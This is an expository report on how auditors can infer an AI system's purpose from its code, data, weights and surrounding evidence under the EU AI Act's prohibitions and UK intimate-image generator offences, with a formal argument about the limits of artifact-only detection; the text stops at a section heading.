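# Inferring an AI system's purpose from its code, data and weights: what auditors can verify when rules prohibit uses

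## Rules that prohibit uses, and what an auditor is given to inspect

In an AI audit, someone who did not build an AI system examines it to find out whether the system or the people running it comply with a rule. Some auditors work for regulators, some for firms that the developer hires, and some for customers. They usually get a set of files or a login to a running system. But many of the rules concern what people do with a system, and the same files can serve a lawful use and a prohibited one equally well. So the auditor has to infer the system's purpose from material that may contain little evidence of it.

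The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes this a practical problem. Article 5 of the Act prohibits eight practices in its original text and two more from 2 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the article bans uses of technology rather than the technology itself. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The think tank found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, so at that point no decided case showed what proof of purpose a regulator or court would accept.

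The Act refers throughout to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Typically, a software company is the provider and its business customer is the deployer.

### What a rule can target

The simplest kind of rule concerns a component of the system. If a ministry forbids its suppliers to build on models from a certain developer, an auditor can look for that developer's model among the files. A rule can also concern a capability, meaning what a system can do, regardless of who uses it or why. The AI Act has a rule of this kind for general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that such a model counts as a systemic risk once it reaches a defined level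 of capability or the European Commission designates it as one, and that its provider then has extra duties such as model evaluation and risk assessment. An auditor can check a capability by testing the model, and the developer's plans for it hardly matter.

Prohibitions that depend on purpose are harder to audit. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems whose purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV footage, but a crawler that gathers the same photographs for another purpose could run nearly the same code. The rule also does not fully separate purpose from capability, since Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, interprets the ban in *Prohibited practices* as applying once a database can be used for facial recognition, even if that is not its only purpose.

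Finally, a rule can prohibit a use but nothing that comes before it. Unlike the rest of the list, Article 5(1)(h) covers only the use of a system, in this case by police to identify people in public places, live and at a distance, from their faces or other biometric features. A vendor does not break the rule by selling such a system, and a prohibited use does not change the files on the server.

Whether a *purpose-defined rule* applies depends on what a system is for, or what people use it for, not on what it contains. The bans on face scraping and live identification are of this type. Some rules mix the types, such as the newest prohibition in Article 5, which concerns AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce intimate images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which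 added the prohibition, providers remain free to develop the technical capability to generate images. They break the rule if they market a system that they intend for such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards to stop or reduce that output. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. An auditor examining an image generator would therefore need different evidence against the company that sells it than against the customer who runs it.

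### One product, two customers

Suppose a company sells software that infers people's emotions from webcam video of their faces. A clinic buys it so that therapists can follow how patients respond during sessions, and a call centre buys it to monitor its staff. The company ships identical files to both customers.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), prohibits placing on the market, "the putting into service for this specific purpose", and using AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". Comments that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) sent to the Dutch data protection authority quote an exception for systems whose use is intended to be "put in place or into the market for medical or safety ...". The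 exception depends on the reason for the intended use, and that reason cannot be compiled into a program.

The European Commission presented its reading of Article 5 on 4 February 2025 in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, but they are the best indication so far of how authorities will apply the text. They leave little doubt about the call centre. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary gives, as its example of the prohibited practice, call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger.

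The clinic is lawful for a reason that needs some care. Its patients are not at work, so the ban probably does not reach them in the first place. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the same think tank's commentary on this one prohibition, a system that reads the emotions of customers on business premises falls outside the ban, and patients look like a parallel case. The medical exception does its work when the patient is also an employee in the relevant setting, for instance when an employer's own health service offers the therapy. In that setting the Commission reads the exception narrowly:

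- A therapeutic use qualifies only if the product is a medical device with a CE mark, the mark by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements.
- General monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout, does not qualify.
- "Safety" means protecting life and health, and does not stretch to protecting property or preventing fraud.
- Nobody may reuse the data for another purpose.

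Whether emotion recognition is prohibited can depend on whose emotions the software infers and who can see the results, not only on whether it is used in a clinic or a call centre. If a clinic's software scores the therapist as well as the patient on a video call, the clinic is inferring the emotions of someone at work. The Commission addresses such mixed cases only briefly, asking for assurance that "no employees are being tracked" and that sufficient safeguards exist. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that a call centre may analyse its callers' voices for anger or impatience, provided that it does not track its employees' emotions at the same time. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, it may even analyse its own staff for their personal training, as long as the results do not go to those responsible for human resources.

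Other elements of the ban concern the system itself, so an auditor can look for them in the product. The ban applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data derived by technical processing from a person's body or behaviour, such as facial images. It doesn't cover software that infers mood from written text, or software that detects fatigue or pain, which the Act treats as physical states rather than emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a side function, such as a meeting transcriber that also labels moods.

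The example is realistic. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The decision predates the AI Act and rests on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which still applies to both the clinic and the call centre. Calling the clinic's use "lawful" therefore means only that Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit it. The Act classifies emotion recognition that it does not ban as *high-risk*, and places many duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

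### The artifacts and the levels of access

An artifact is any object an auditor can inspect. The emotion product's source code is the set of instructions its programmers wrote to take frames from the camera, find the face, pass it to a model and display a score. The dependency list names the outside software the program needs in order to run, perhaps a library for detecting faces.

The model learned from training data, most likely many pictures of faces that people had labelled with emotions. Its developers may then have fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model retains the results of this training as weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Sometimes fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers distribute separately from the base model (the common kind is called LoRA). If the product also uses a language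 model, say to write a summary after each session, it will have a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before any user's input. A system prompt can state a purpose outright, but a customer can often rewrite it after the sale.

Logs are the records a system keeps as it runs, such as who used it, when, and with what result. The clinic and the call centre in the example receive identical code, data, weights and prompts. Logs are the only item on the list created after delivery, as each customer uses the system.

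Auditors may also get different levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, such as the score the model gives a video. Grey-box access adds the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. White-box access includes the weights themselves. Each level gives a fuller view of what the model does, but none identifies the customer.

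### What the authorities may demand

A private auditor sees whatever the contract allows. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, have legal powers from two sources. The first is the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, which sets out general powers in Article 14(4) (European Union, 2024). The AI Act extends this regulation to every AI system the Act covers, and later adds special rules for high-risk systems in Article 74 (European Commission, *Article 74*).

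| What the authority can obtain | Legal basis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, technical specifications, data and information on technical aspects, including embedded software | Regulation 2019/1020, Art. 14(4)(a) | Any AI system; embedded software only as far as the authority needs it to assess compliance |
| Details of the supply chain and distribution network | Art. 14(4)(b) | Any AI system, where relevant to compliance |
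| Unannounced inspections and entry to business premises | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e) | Any AI system |
| Product samples, if need be under a cover identity, and the right to reverse-engineer them | Art. 14(4)(j) | Any AI system |
| Full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing datasets | AI Act, Art. 74(12) | High-risk systems only; where relevant, and limited to what the authority's tasks require |
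| Source code | AI Act, Art. 74(13) | High-risk systems only; on a reasoned request, and under the two conditions below |

An authority must use all the general powers proportionately, and its member state may require it to go through a court to use them. Access to source code has stricter conditions. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the testing and auditing it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

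The condition about technical requirements fits the emotion case badly. An authority that suspects the company of selling a staff-monitoring tool wants to prove a breach of Article 5, but Article 74(13) allows access to source code for checking compliance with the technical requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the rules that classify emotion recognition as high-risk, and the duties that come with them, to 2 December 2027, although the ban itself has applied since February 2025. On a plain reading, the special rights to datasets and source code don't apply in such a case until then, and the authority must rely on its general powers. It might try to get the code through the general right to "embedded software", but the provider could answer that the stricter and more specific rule in the AI Act governs source code.

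Neither special rule mentions model weights. An authority could ask for them as technical data, or buy a copy of the product and take it apart. Buying a copy works if the company ships its model to customers, but if the model runs on the company's own servers, a purchased account gives only black-box access.

The 2026 amendments changed who supervises AI systems but not the wording of Article 74. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If the seller of the emotion software had also built the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the seller while a national authority supervised the call centre, and the evidence about one product would be split between them. Besides the general powers, the AI Office can order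 a company to give access to its system and explain it, question staff during an inspection, and require the company to retain data. A national authority that cannot get information about another company's underlying model can ask the AI Office for it and should receive an answer within 30 days, but again only for high-risk systems.

Powers granted by law also need someone to exercise them. In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight national contact points on the Commission's list, out of 27 member states.

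An authority's less technical powers may be more useful for determining a system's purpose than access to its source code. Unlike the source code, a customer list, which falls under the distribution network, would show that a call centre had bought the software, and an unannounced visit to that call centre could show whose faces the cameras point at.

### The order of the work

An auditor begins by breaking the wording of the rule into checkable facts. One of these is the intended purpose, which in EU law depends on what the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation state. Before opening any files, it helps to ask which of those facts inspection could settle even in principle, and to learn from malware analysts, who have long had to classify programs that both administrators and criminals use. The auditor then examines the artifacts, roughly in order of how easily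 a person can read them, starting with code and dependencies, then data, then weights. Next, the auditor runs the system to see what it does and what its safeguards stop. The auditor then looks outside the product, at the buyer and the end use (what the final recipient does with it), as export-control officials do, and at advertising, distribution and logs. Only after these steps, the auditor weighs all the evidence together, taking account of how common prohibited use is among products of that kind, and writes a finding that claims no more than the evidence supports.

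## Turning the legal wording into facts that can be checked

Two laws can ban the same app but require different proof, because one depends on what the seller wrote about the app and the other on what the app does when someone tries it. An auditor who opens the files before working out which fact matters under the law may collect evidence about the wrong one.

### Intended purpose

The AI Act's usual term is *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines it as the use for which the provider intends a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider specifies it in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements, and technical documentation (quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

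The auditor therefore only has to find out what the company told its customers and wrote in its technical file, not what its founders privately hoped for. Because the legal wording also refers to context, a description of the technology is not enough. For emotion software, "helps therapists follow how patients respond during a session" is an intended purpose that an auditor can compare with the words of a prohibition, whereas "infers emotions from webcam video" only describes what the software does.

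The term "intended purpose" comes from EU product law, where a maker's declaration of what a product is for determines which requirements the product must meet. The EU's medical device rules define the term in much the same way, and it was central to *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a case before the EU's Court of Justice. BioSemi sold a system called ActiveTwo that recorded human brain activity. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified ActiveTwo as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so the possibility that a hospital could use ActiveTwo for diagnosis did not make it a medical device.

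Nobody could have decided that case by taking the recorder apart. The judgment also leaves a gap for auditors who find internal messages. An engineer's message telling a colleague that everyone knows what customers will really do with the product is not, on an ordinary reading, information that the provider supplies. An authority would surely still use it, either to argue that the official description is a sham or to show that the company foresaw the misuse.

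Auditors can also check whether a rule uses the term. The ban on emotion recognition at work does not, and it covers use as well as sale. A call centre that buys software designed for clinics and uses it on its own staff can therefore break the ban, whatever the provider wrote in the brochure.

### Which documents count, and when a disclaimer fails

The Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026. They cover only whether a system is high-risk, and they would not bind a court even in final form. But they interpret a definition that applies throughout the Act, so their reasoning should also apply to any prohibition that uses the words "intended purpose".

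For systems with several possible uses, paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the instructions, sales material and technical documentation covered by the definition. An auditor should collect all of these, in the versions that applied when the company sold the system, because the Commission reads them together. If they present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

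A system's capabilities can therefore be evidence of its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a text-analysis tool "for any team" and never mentions recruitment, which is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but the tool ranks job applications well. A test showing this would support the view that recruitment is part of the tool's intended purpose, but only because the company's documents left the matter open. If they had clearly excluded recruitment throughout, the same result would be much weaker evidence.

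Under paragraph 12, it is also not enough for a provider to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes those uses. The Commission expects limits on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. By the same reasoning, the seller of the emotion software could not rely on a clause forbidding use on employees if its home page showed a dashboard of call-centre agents ranked by mood. An auditor can look for such conflicts without any access to the system, by comparing each exclusion with each advertisement, example and screenshot.

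The draft treats *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, defined in Article 3(13), as the opposite of intended use. The Commission stresses that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 brings some foreseeable uses inside it. These positions are compatible if the provider's own materials determine which uses count as misuse. A customer who tries a use that the provider has credibly excluded is then misusing the system, although the same act would be intended use if the provider had left it open.

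According to the Commission, distributors, importers and deployers can take on a provider's obligations if they modify a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The auditor must then read the new provider's materials. Under Article 25 of the Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the original provider must help the new one with documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer may therefore deprive the auditor of evidence about the product, even if it is weak evidence of what the product is really for.

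### Whether a provider can define its way out

If the law takes a system's purpose from the provider's documents, a provider can apparently escape the law by wording them differently. *Brain Products v BioSemi* gives this objection some support, because the manufacturer's intention decided whether a whole body of product law applied.

The Commission's draft reply is that an exclusion has no effect when the rest of the presentation contradicts it. This position is stronger than its draft status suggests, because it follows from the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(12) lists sales materials and statements alongside instructions and technical documentation and gives none of them priority, so an exclusion in the terms of service is one statement among many. A company that wants customers for a prohibited use generally has to let them know that its product is suited to that use, and whatever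 it tells them becomes evidence of the intended purpose.

That reply does not work against a provider that keeps its documents consistent. The emotion company could remove every mention of workplaces from its materials, repeat the exclusion on every page, and still sell to any call centre that places an order. On the wording of Article 3(12), its product would have a lawful intended purpose even if half its revenue came from call centres. An authority could argue that the company's order confirmations and sales calls count as "statements", which seems a fair reading, but it would have to obtain them first. Otherwise it would have to pursue each call centre for its own prohibited use.

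The Commission's approach may also catch providers who have nothing to hide. Under paragraph 12, a provider who releases a general tool with only a brief description may have given it every feasible high-risk purpose. The draft makes providers responsible for describing the intended use unambiguously, which rewards long and careful documentation, but companies that produce such documentation may not build less dangerous systems.

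Lawmakers who worry about disciplined providers can choose wording that depends less on what providers say about a system's purpose. The recent rules on AI-generated intimate images show several ways to do this.

### The EU ban on intimate-image generators

The EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, 2026). National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

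Purpose matters only if the system produces the kind of material the ban covers. Point (ba), which Regulation 2026/1744 added to Article 5(1), covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. According to recital 12, realism refers to the person's face, voice or body and not to the setting, so a lifelike nude on the moon is covered but a cartoon is not. Editing an existing intimate image is not covered if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown, as when someone only adjusts the contrast.

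An auditor can judge realism and nudity by looking at an output, but needs other evidence to establish whether the person shown exists and agreed. The recital adds a more concrete check for systems whose providers intend them to make intimate images lawfully. Under it, the provider should distribute the system in a way that makes it possible to collect consent reliably and to demonstrate it. If a seller of such a tool has no consent records and no means of keeping them, an auditor can report that alone as a finding.

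Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. It has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and recital 13 mentions legitimate red-teaming, in which testers assess compliance by trying to make a system produce prohibited output. Because the exception depends on national law, auditors need to check that it covers them before they run such a test.

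For both kinds of material, the regulation then sets three tests, two for providers and one for deployers.

**Intended purpose.** The auditor applies Article 3(12) and uses documents to decide whether a provider intends its system to generate the material. If a seller advertises an app as a way to undress people in photographs, the auditor can fail it on this test without installing it.

**Foreseeable output without safeguards.** A provider can also break the ban with a system whose documents are spotless. An authority would have to establish four facts:

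1. Something in the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions makes the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable.
2. The output is reproducible.
3. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

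None of these facts depends on what the provider wanted, and an auditor can investigate the first three by examining and running the system. However, the regulation does not say how many attempts or successes make an output "reproducible", though the word seems to exclude a single chance result. It also does not define a "significant technical modification". Training an adapter on a collection of nude photographs takes data, time and some skill, whereas loading a published adapter may take a few clicks. If loading one is not a significant modification, the provider of an open image model might have to consider every adapter in circulation when it designs its safeguards.

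The standard for safeguards is the hardest part. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output. Recital 12 sounds more lenient, because it treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output in each specific case. A filter that stops 99% of attempts greatly reduces that likelihood, but if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one image. A court may use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the recital's wording. The word "demonstrably" also matters to the auditor, because a provider that has never measured its filter will struggle to show that even an effective one works.

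Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards that are found in different places. Data cleaning affects the training set, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, affects the weights. Prompt guardrails and content filters run as software around the model. Abuse detection and complaint handling are part of the company's operations. An auditor who receives only the weights may conclude that a system has no safeguards when most of them run on the provider's servers. An auditor who sees well-designed software may miss that nobody reads the complaints. The wording of the rule determines which safeguards the auditor must ask for.

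Because providers have a duty to correct misuse, the enquiry also covers what happens after release. If users report a way round the filter, the relevant facts include when the provider learned of it and what it did next. Under the recital, what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source, since a company cannot take back weights it has published. Providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface are expected to do more, which could include following up and reporting cases of misuse.

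For a deployer, only the purpose of the use matters, whether the system was a nudification app, a lawful image editor, or a model whose safeguards the deployer circumvented. Recital 12 excludes accidental generation and protects someone who uses a badly safeguarded system for lawful images. A single prohibited file on a customer's computer therefore proves little by itself. Records of the prompt, the uploaded photograph and any repeated attempts would be much better evidence of whether the customer wanted the result.

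On the day this ban took effect, the Commission opened draft guidelines on it for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle the meaning of some of the terms above. Until the Commission adopts it, auditors should state in their findings which reading of "reliably" and "significant" they assume.

### Two British formulas

Under Section 99 of the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Purported intimate images are, broadly, fakes that look like intimate photographs or films of a person. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which seems wide enough to cover model weights, an adapter or a website. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

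A court decides whether a person made or supplied the thing for that use by considering whether a reasonable person would think so, "having regard to all the circumstances". Section 99 does not list the documents that count. Suppose an app has bland instructions, but its name is a pun on undressing and other websites earn a commission by advertising it as a way to see classmates naked. Under Article 3(12), the company could argue that it did not supply those advertisements. Under section 99, who wrote them would matter much less, because they are among the circumstances. The auditor therefore has to search more widely, and the result is harder to predict because two reasonable people may weigh the same circumstances differently.

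In England and Wales, the prosecution can prove its case without mentioning safeguards, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to create such images without consent. In the EU, the lack of adequate safeguards is part of what makes the system prohibited, so an authority relying on that test has to show that they were lacking.

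The two standards also differ in content, since section 99 concerns effort while recital 12 of the EU regulation also covers results. On the wording alone, a company that did everything reasonable but failed to stop the images could have a defence in England and still might break the EU ban. Consent is part of the EU definition of the prohibited material but comes up only in the defence in section 99, so the maker of a tool for consenting adults may need to rely on its precautions from the start.

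The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance on these offences. Other laws cover people who only use such a tool. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to deliberately make or request an intimate picture of another person, unless that person agreed or the accused reasonably believed that they had. Bailie also reports that some countries have introduced consent-based offences that require no proof of motive. In such cases, messages between the user and the person depicted may be more useful evidence than anything in the software.

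Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which had not come into force by late July 2026, covers generators of child sexual abuse images and uses another formula. It criminalises making or adapting a thing for use in creating such images, and possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted" for that use, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section has no reasonable-person clause setting out how a court should decide what a thing was made for.

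Under the words "made or adapted", whether a model is a prohibited generator depends on how it was produced. In a possession case, the prosecution must show that the model is such a generator, but not what the accused planned to do with it. A general image model does not seem to qualify merely because someone could get it to produce an abuse image. An adapter that its maker trained on abuse images very probably does, and it still qualifies when someone else downloads it. The best evidence is therefore likely to be the fine-tuning data, the training settings and whatever the maker wrote at the time. A similar phrase, "specially designed", has caused difficulty in export law for decades.

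Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who was sent one without asking for it has a defence against a possession charge if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The liability of a website operator that stores other people's files can depend on when the operator learned what a file was and how promptly it removed the file. These provisions matter to auditors themselves, because anyone who keeps a copy to examine it also possesses it. The section protects acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime and has special defences for the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but it does not mention commercial auditors.

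### A threshold that needs no purpose

The AI Act also has a rule that depends on none of this. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the capabilities that trigger extra duties for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications). An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) covers training compute.

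For a transformer, the usual design of a language model, engineers commonly estimate the number of operations as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repetitions. A model with 400 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the line. An auditor with the weights can count *N* directly. *D* has to come from the provider's training records, or from an independent estimate based on how many chips ran and for how long.

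The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. But neither the provider's marketing nor its customers' use of the model changes the amount of training compute. This makes the threshold clear but less relevant to prohibited uses. The compute figure doesn't show whether anyone uses the model to infer employees' emotions or make fake nude images of strangers, and small models that can do either may have needed only a tiny fraction of that compute.

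The table sets out what each formula requires.

| Wording | Fact to be shown | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (AI Act, Art. 3(12)) | The use that the provider's materials, taken together, present | The provider; sales material is often public |
| EU intimate-image ban: intended purpose | The provider's materials present the system as a generator of the prohibited material | The provider; often public |
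| EU intimate-image ban: foreseeable output without safeguards | The system produces the material repeatedly without significant modification, and adequate prevention or correction is missing | The auditor can produce test results; the provider holds safeguard tests and complaint records |
| EU intimate-image ban: deployer's purpose | The deployer used a system in order to make the material | The deployer; also the provider, if it hosts the system and keeps logs |
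| "For use as" a generator (UK, section 99) | A reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied it for that use | The maker, sellers, advertisers and users; the accused must prove reasonable steps |
| "Made or adapted" for use (UK, section 72) | The maker built or altered the thing for creating abuse images | The maker, and traces in the artifact; the accused must prove lack of knowledge |
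| Creating an image without consent (Data (Use and Access) Act 2025) | The user intentionally created or solicited the image, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | The user and the person depicted |
| Training compute (AI Act, Art. 51) | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The provider, and to some extent its cloud supplier |

The last column can change with how a company distributes its product. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may have every customer's prompts, while one that publishes the weights for download usually has none. Other companies may hold records that neither the provider nor its customers would volunteer. On the day the EU ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether nudification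 apps were available on their services and what the companies had done to stop the apps from spreading.

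## What inspection alone cannot settle, and the arguments that show it

An auditor who has the emotion company's complete source code, training data and weights may still be unable to tell whether anyone is breaking the law. One difficulty is mathematical: no general method can determine from a program's text everything the program will do. But even an auditor who knew exactly what the program does could not tell from the program whether a clinic or a call centre was using it, because both run identical copies. The auditor could watch what a customer does with the program and still find more than one reason that would explain it. Better tools help a good deal with reading code, but they hardly help with telling the clinic's copy from the call centre's.

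### From code to behaviour

The basic result about reading programs is Rice's theorem, which Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. A behavioural property depends on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, not on its text. Any search tool can check whether a file contains the word "employee", but whether the program will ever output an employee's emotion score depends on what happens when it runs. Rice worked with programs that list whole numbers, but the result carries over to other kinds.

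The usual proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it for all programs. A perfect checker for the property "this program sends an emotion score to an employer" could be used to solve it. For any program P, we could block everything P tries to send and add an instruction after the end of P that sends a score. The combined program would send a score if P stops and nothing if P runs forever, so the checker's answer would show whether P stops. Since no program can do this for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) uses this construction for computer viruses, and redirects P's changes to a temporary copy of the file system so that P cannot infect anything by itself.

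Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of viruses, made a more direct argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). A virus here is a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. Cohen imagines a perfect detector D and a program that runs D on its own code, then infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D classifies it as harmless, the program infects others, so D is wrong again.

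Both results concern a method that works for every program, whereas an auditor has to examine only one. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Cohen gave the example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567, which a check of first lines will catch until the virus's author changes that line. Evans lists other ways around these limits. A detector can be right nearly all the time if its users accept some false alarms or misses. One can also run a suspicious program in an environment that blocks harmful actions instead of predicting what it will do. The proof also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could run the program and wait. Waiting is impractical, though, because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

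Rice's theorem may matter less for model weights than for the code around them. A typical image classifier performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on each picture and then stops, so the theorem does not rule out a complete account of its behaviour. In practice, there are too many possible pictures to check them all.

Even if the auditor overcomes all this and knows what a program does, that may not settle its purpose. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus by the definition above when it compiles a new version of itself. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner wants, or a nuisance that the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. Further analysis of the program would not show which of the three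 it is.

### From behaviour to purpose

When artifacts are identical, we can prove exactly how poorly inspection must perform. Suppose the emotion company has sold many identical copies of its software, and a share *p* of the customers use it for a prohibited purpose. A detector receives only one customer's copy and must classify that customer's purpose as prohibited or lawful.

Because every copy is the same, the detector cannot give different answers for different customers except by chance. So whatever happens inside it, it answers "prohibited" with some fixed probability *q*, which is 0 or 1 if it involves no randomness. It makes a mistake when the purpose is prohibited and it answers "lawful", which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and when the purpose is lawful and it answers "prohibited", which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Adding the two gives

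error = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The error rate changes linearly from *p* to 1 − *p* as *q* goes from 0 to 1, so its minimum is at one of the ends. Therefore, no detector that receives only the artifact can have an error rate below min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3, a detector that always answers "lawful" is wrong in 30% of cases, one that always answers "prohibited" is wrong in 70%, and a coin toss is wrong in 50%. A detector that answers "prohibited" at random 30% of the time, to match the known share, is wrong in 42% (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). The detector that always answers "lawful" has the lowest error rate of the four, and its maker could truthfully advertise 70% accuracy even though it never finds a violation.

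The proof applies to detectors with any amount of computing power, skill or access. Neither white-box access to the weights nor inspection by a much more capable AI model would change the 30% figure. Only an additional input, such as the customer's name or logs, can lower it.

In practice, copies often differ a little. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the share of prohibited cases in which the auditor finds artifact *x*, and *f*₀(*x*) the corresponding share of lawful cases. For each *x*, the detector has to settle on an answer and will be wrong about the other group, so it should choose the answer that is wrong less often. The lowest possible error is then

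Σ min(*p f*₁(*x*), (1 − *p*) *f*₀(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all the artifacts that occur. Suppose the emotion software comes in three versions, again with *p* = 0.3 and with invented figures:

| Version | Share of prohibited cases | Share of lawful cases | Prohibited, out of all cases | Lawful, out of all cases | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to a staff rota | 50% | 10% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
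| General version | 40% | 40% | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| Connects to patient records | 10% | 50% | 3% | 35% | 3% |

The differences reduce the minimum error from 30% to 22%. The general version accounts for more than half of the remaining error. It is equally common in both groups, so when an auditor finds it, the chance that the purpose is prohibited is still 30%.

The overlap of the two distributions, Σ min(*f*₁(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)), is 0.6 here. An overlap of 1 gives the same result as identical artifacts, and an overlap of 0 would allow perfect detection. In between, the error is at least min(*p*, 1 − *p*) times the overlap, which is 18% in this example.

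A seller can increase the overlap on purpose. If it expects an audit, it can ship only the general version and offer the rota connection as a separate download, which brings the minimum error back to 30%. An auditor should therefore be careful with a detector that did well on last year's products, because sellers may have since learned what it looks for.

### From actions to intent

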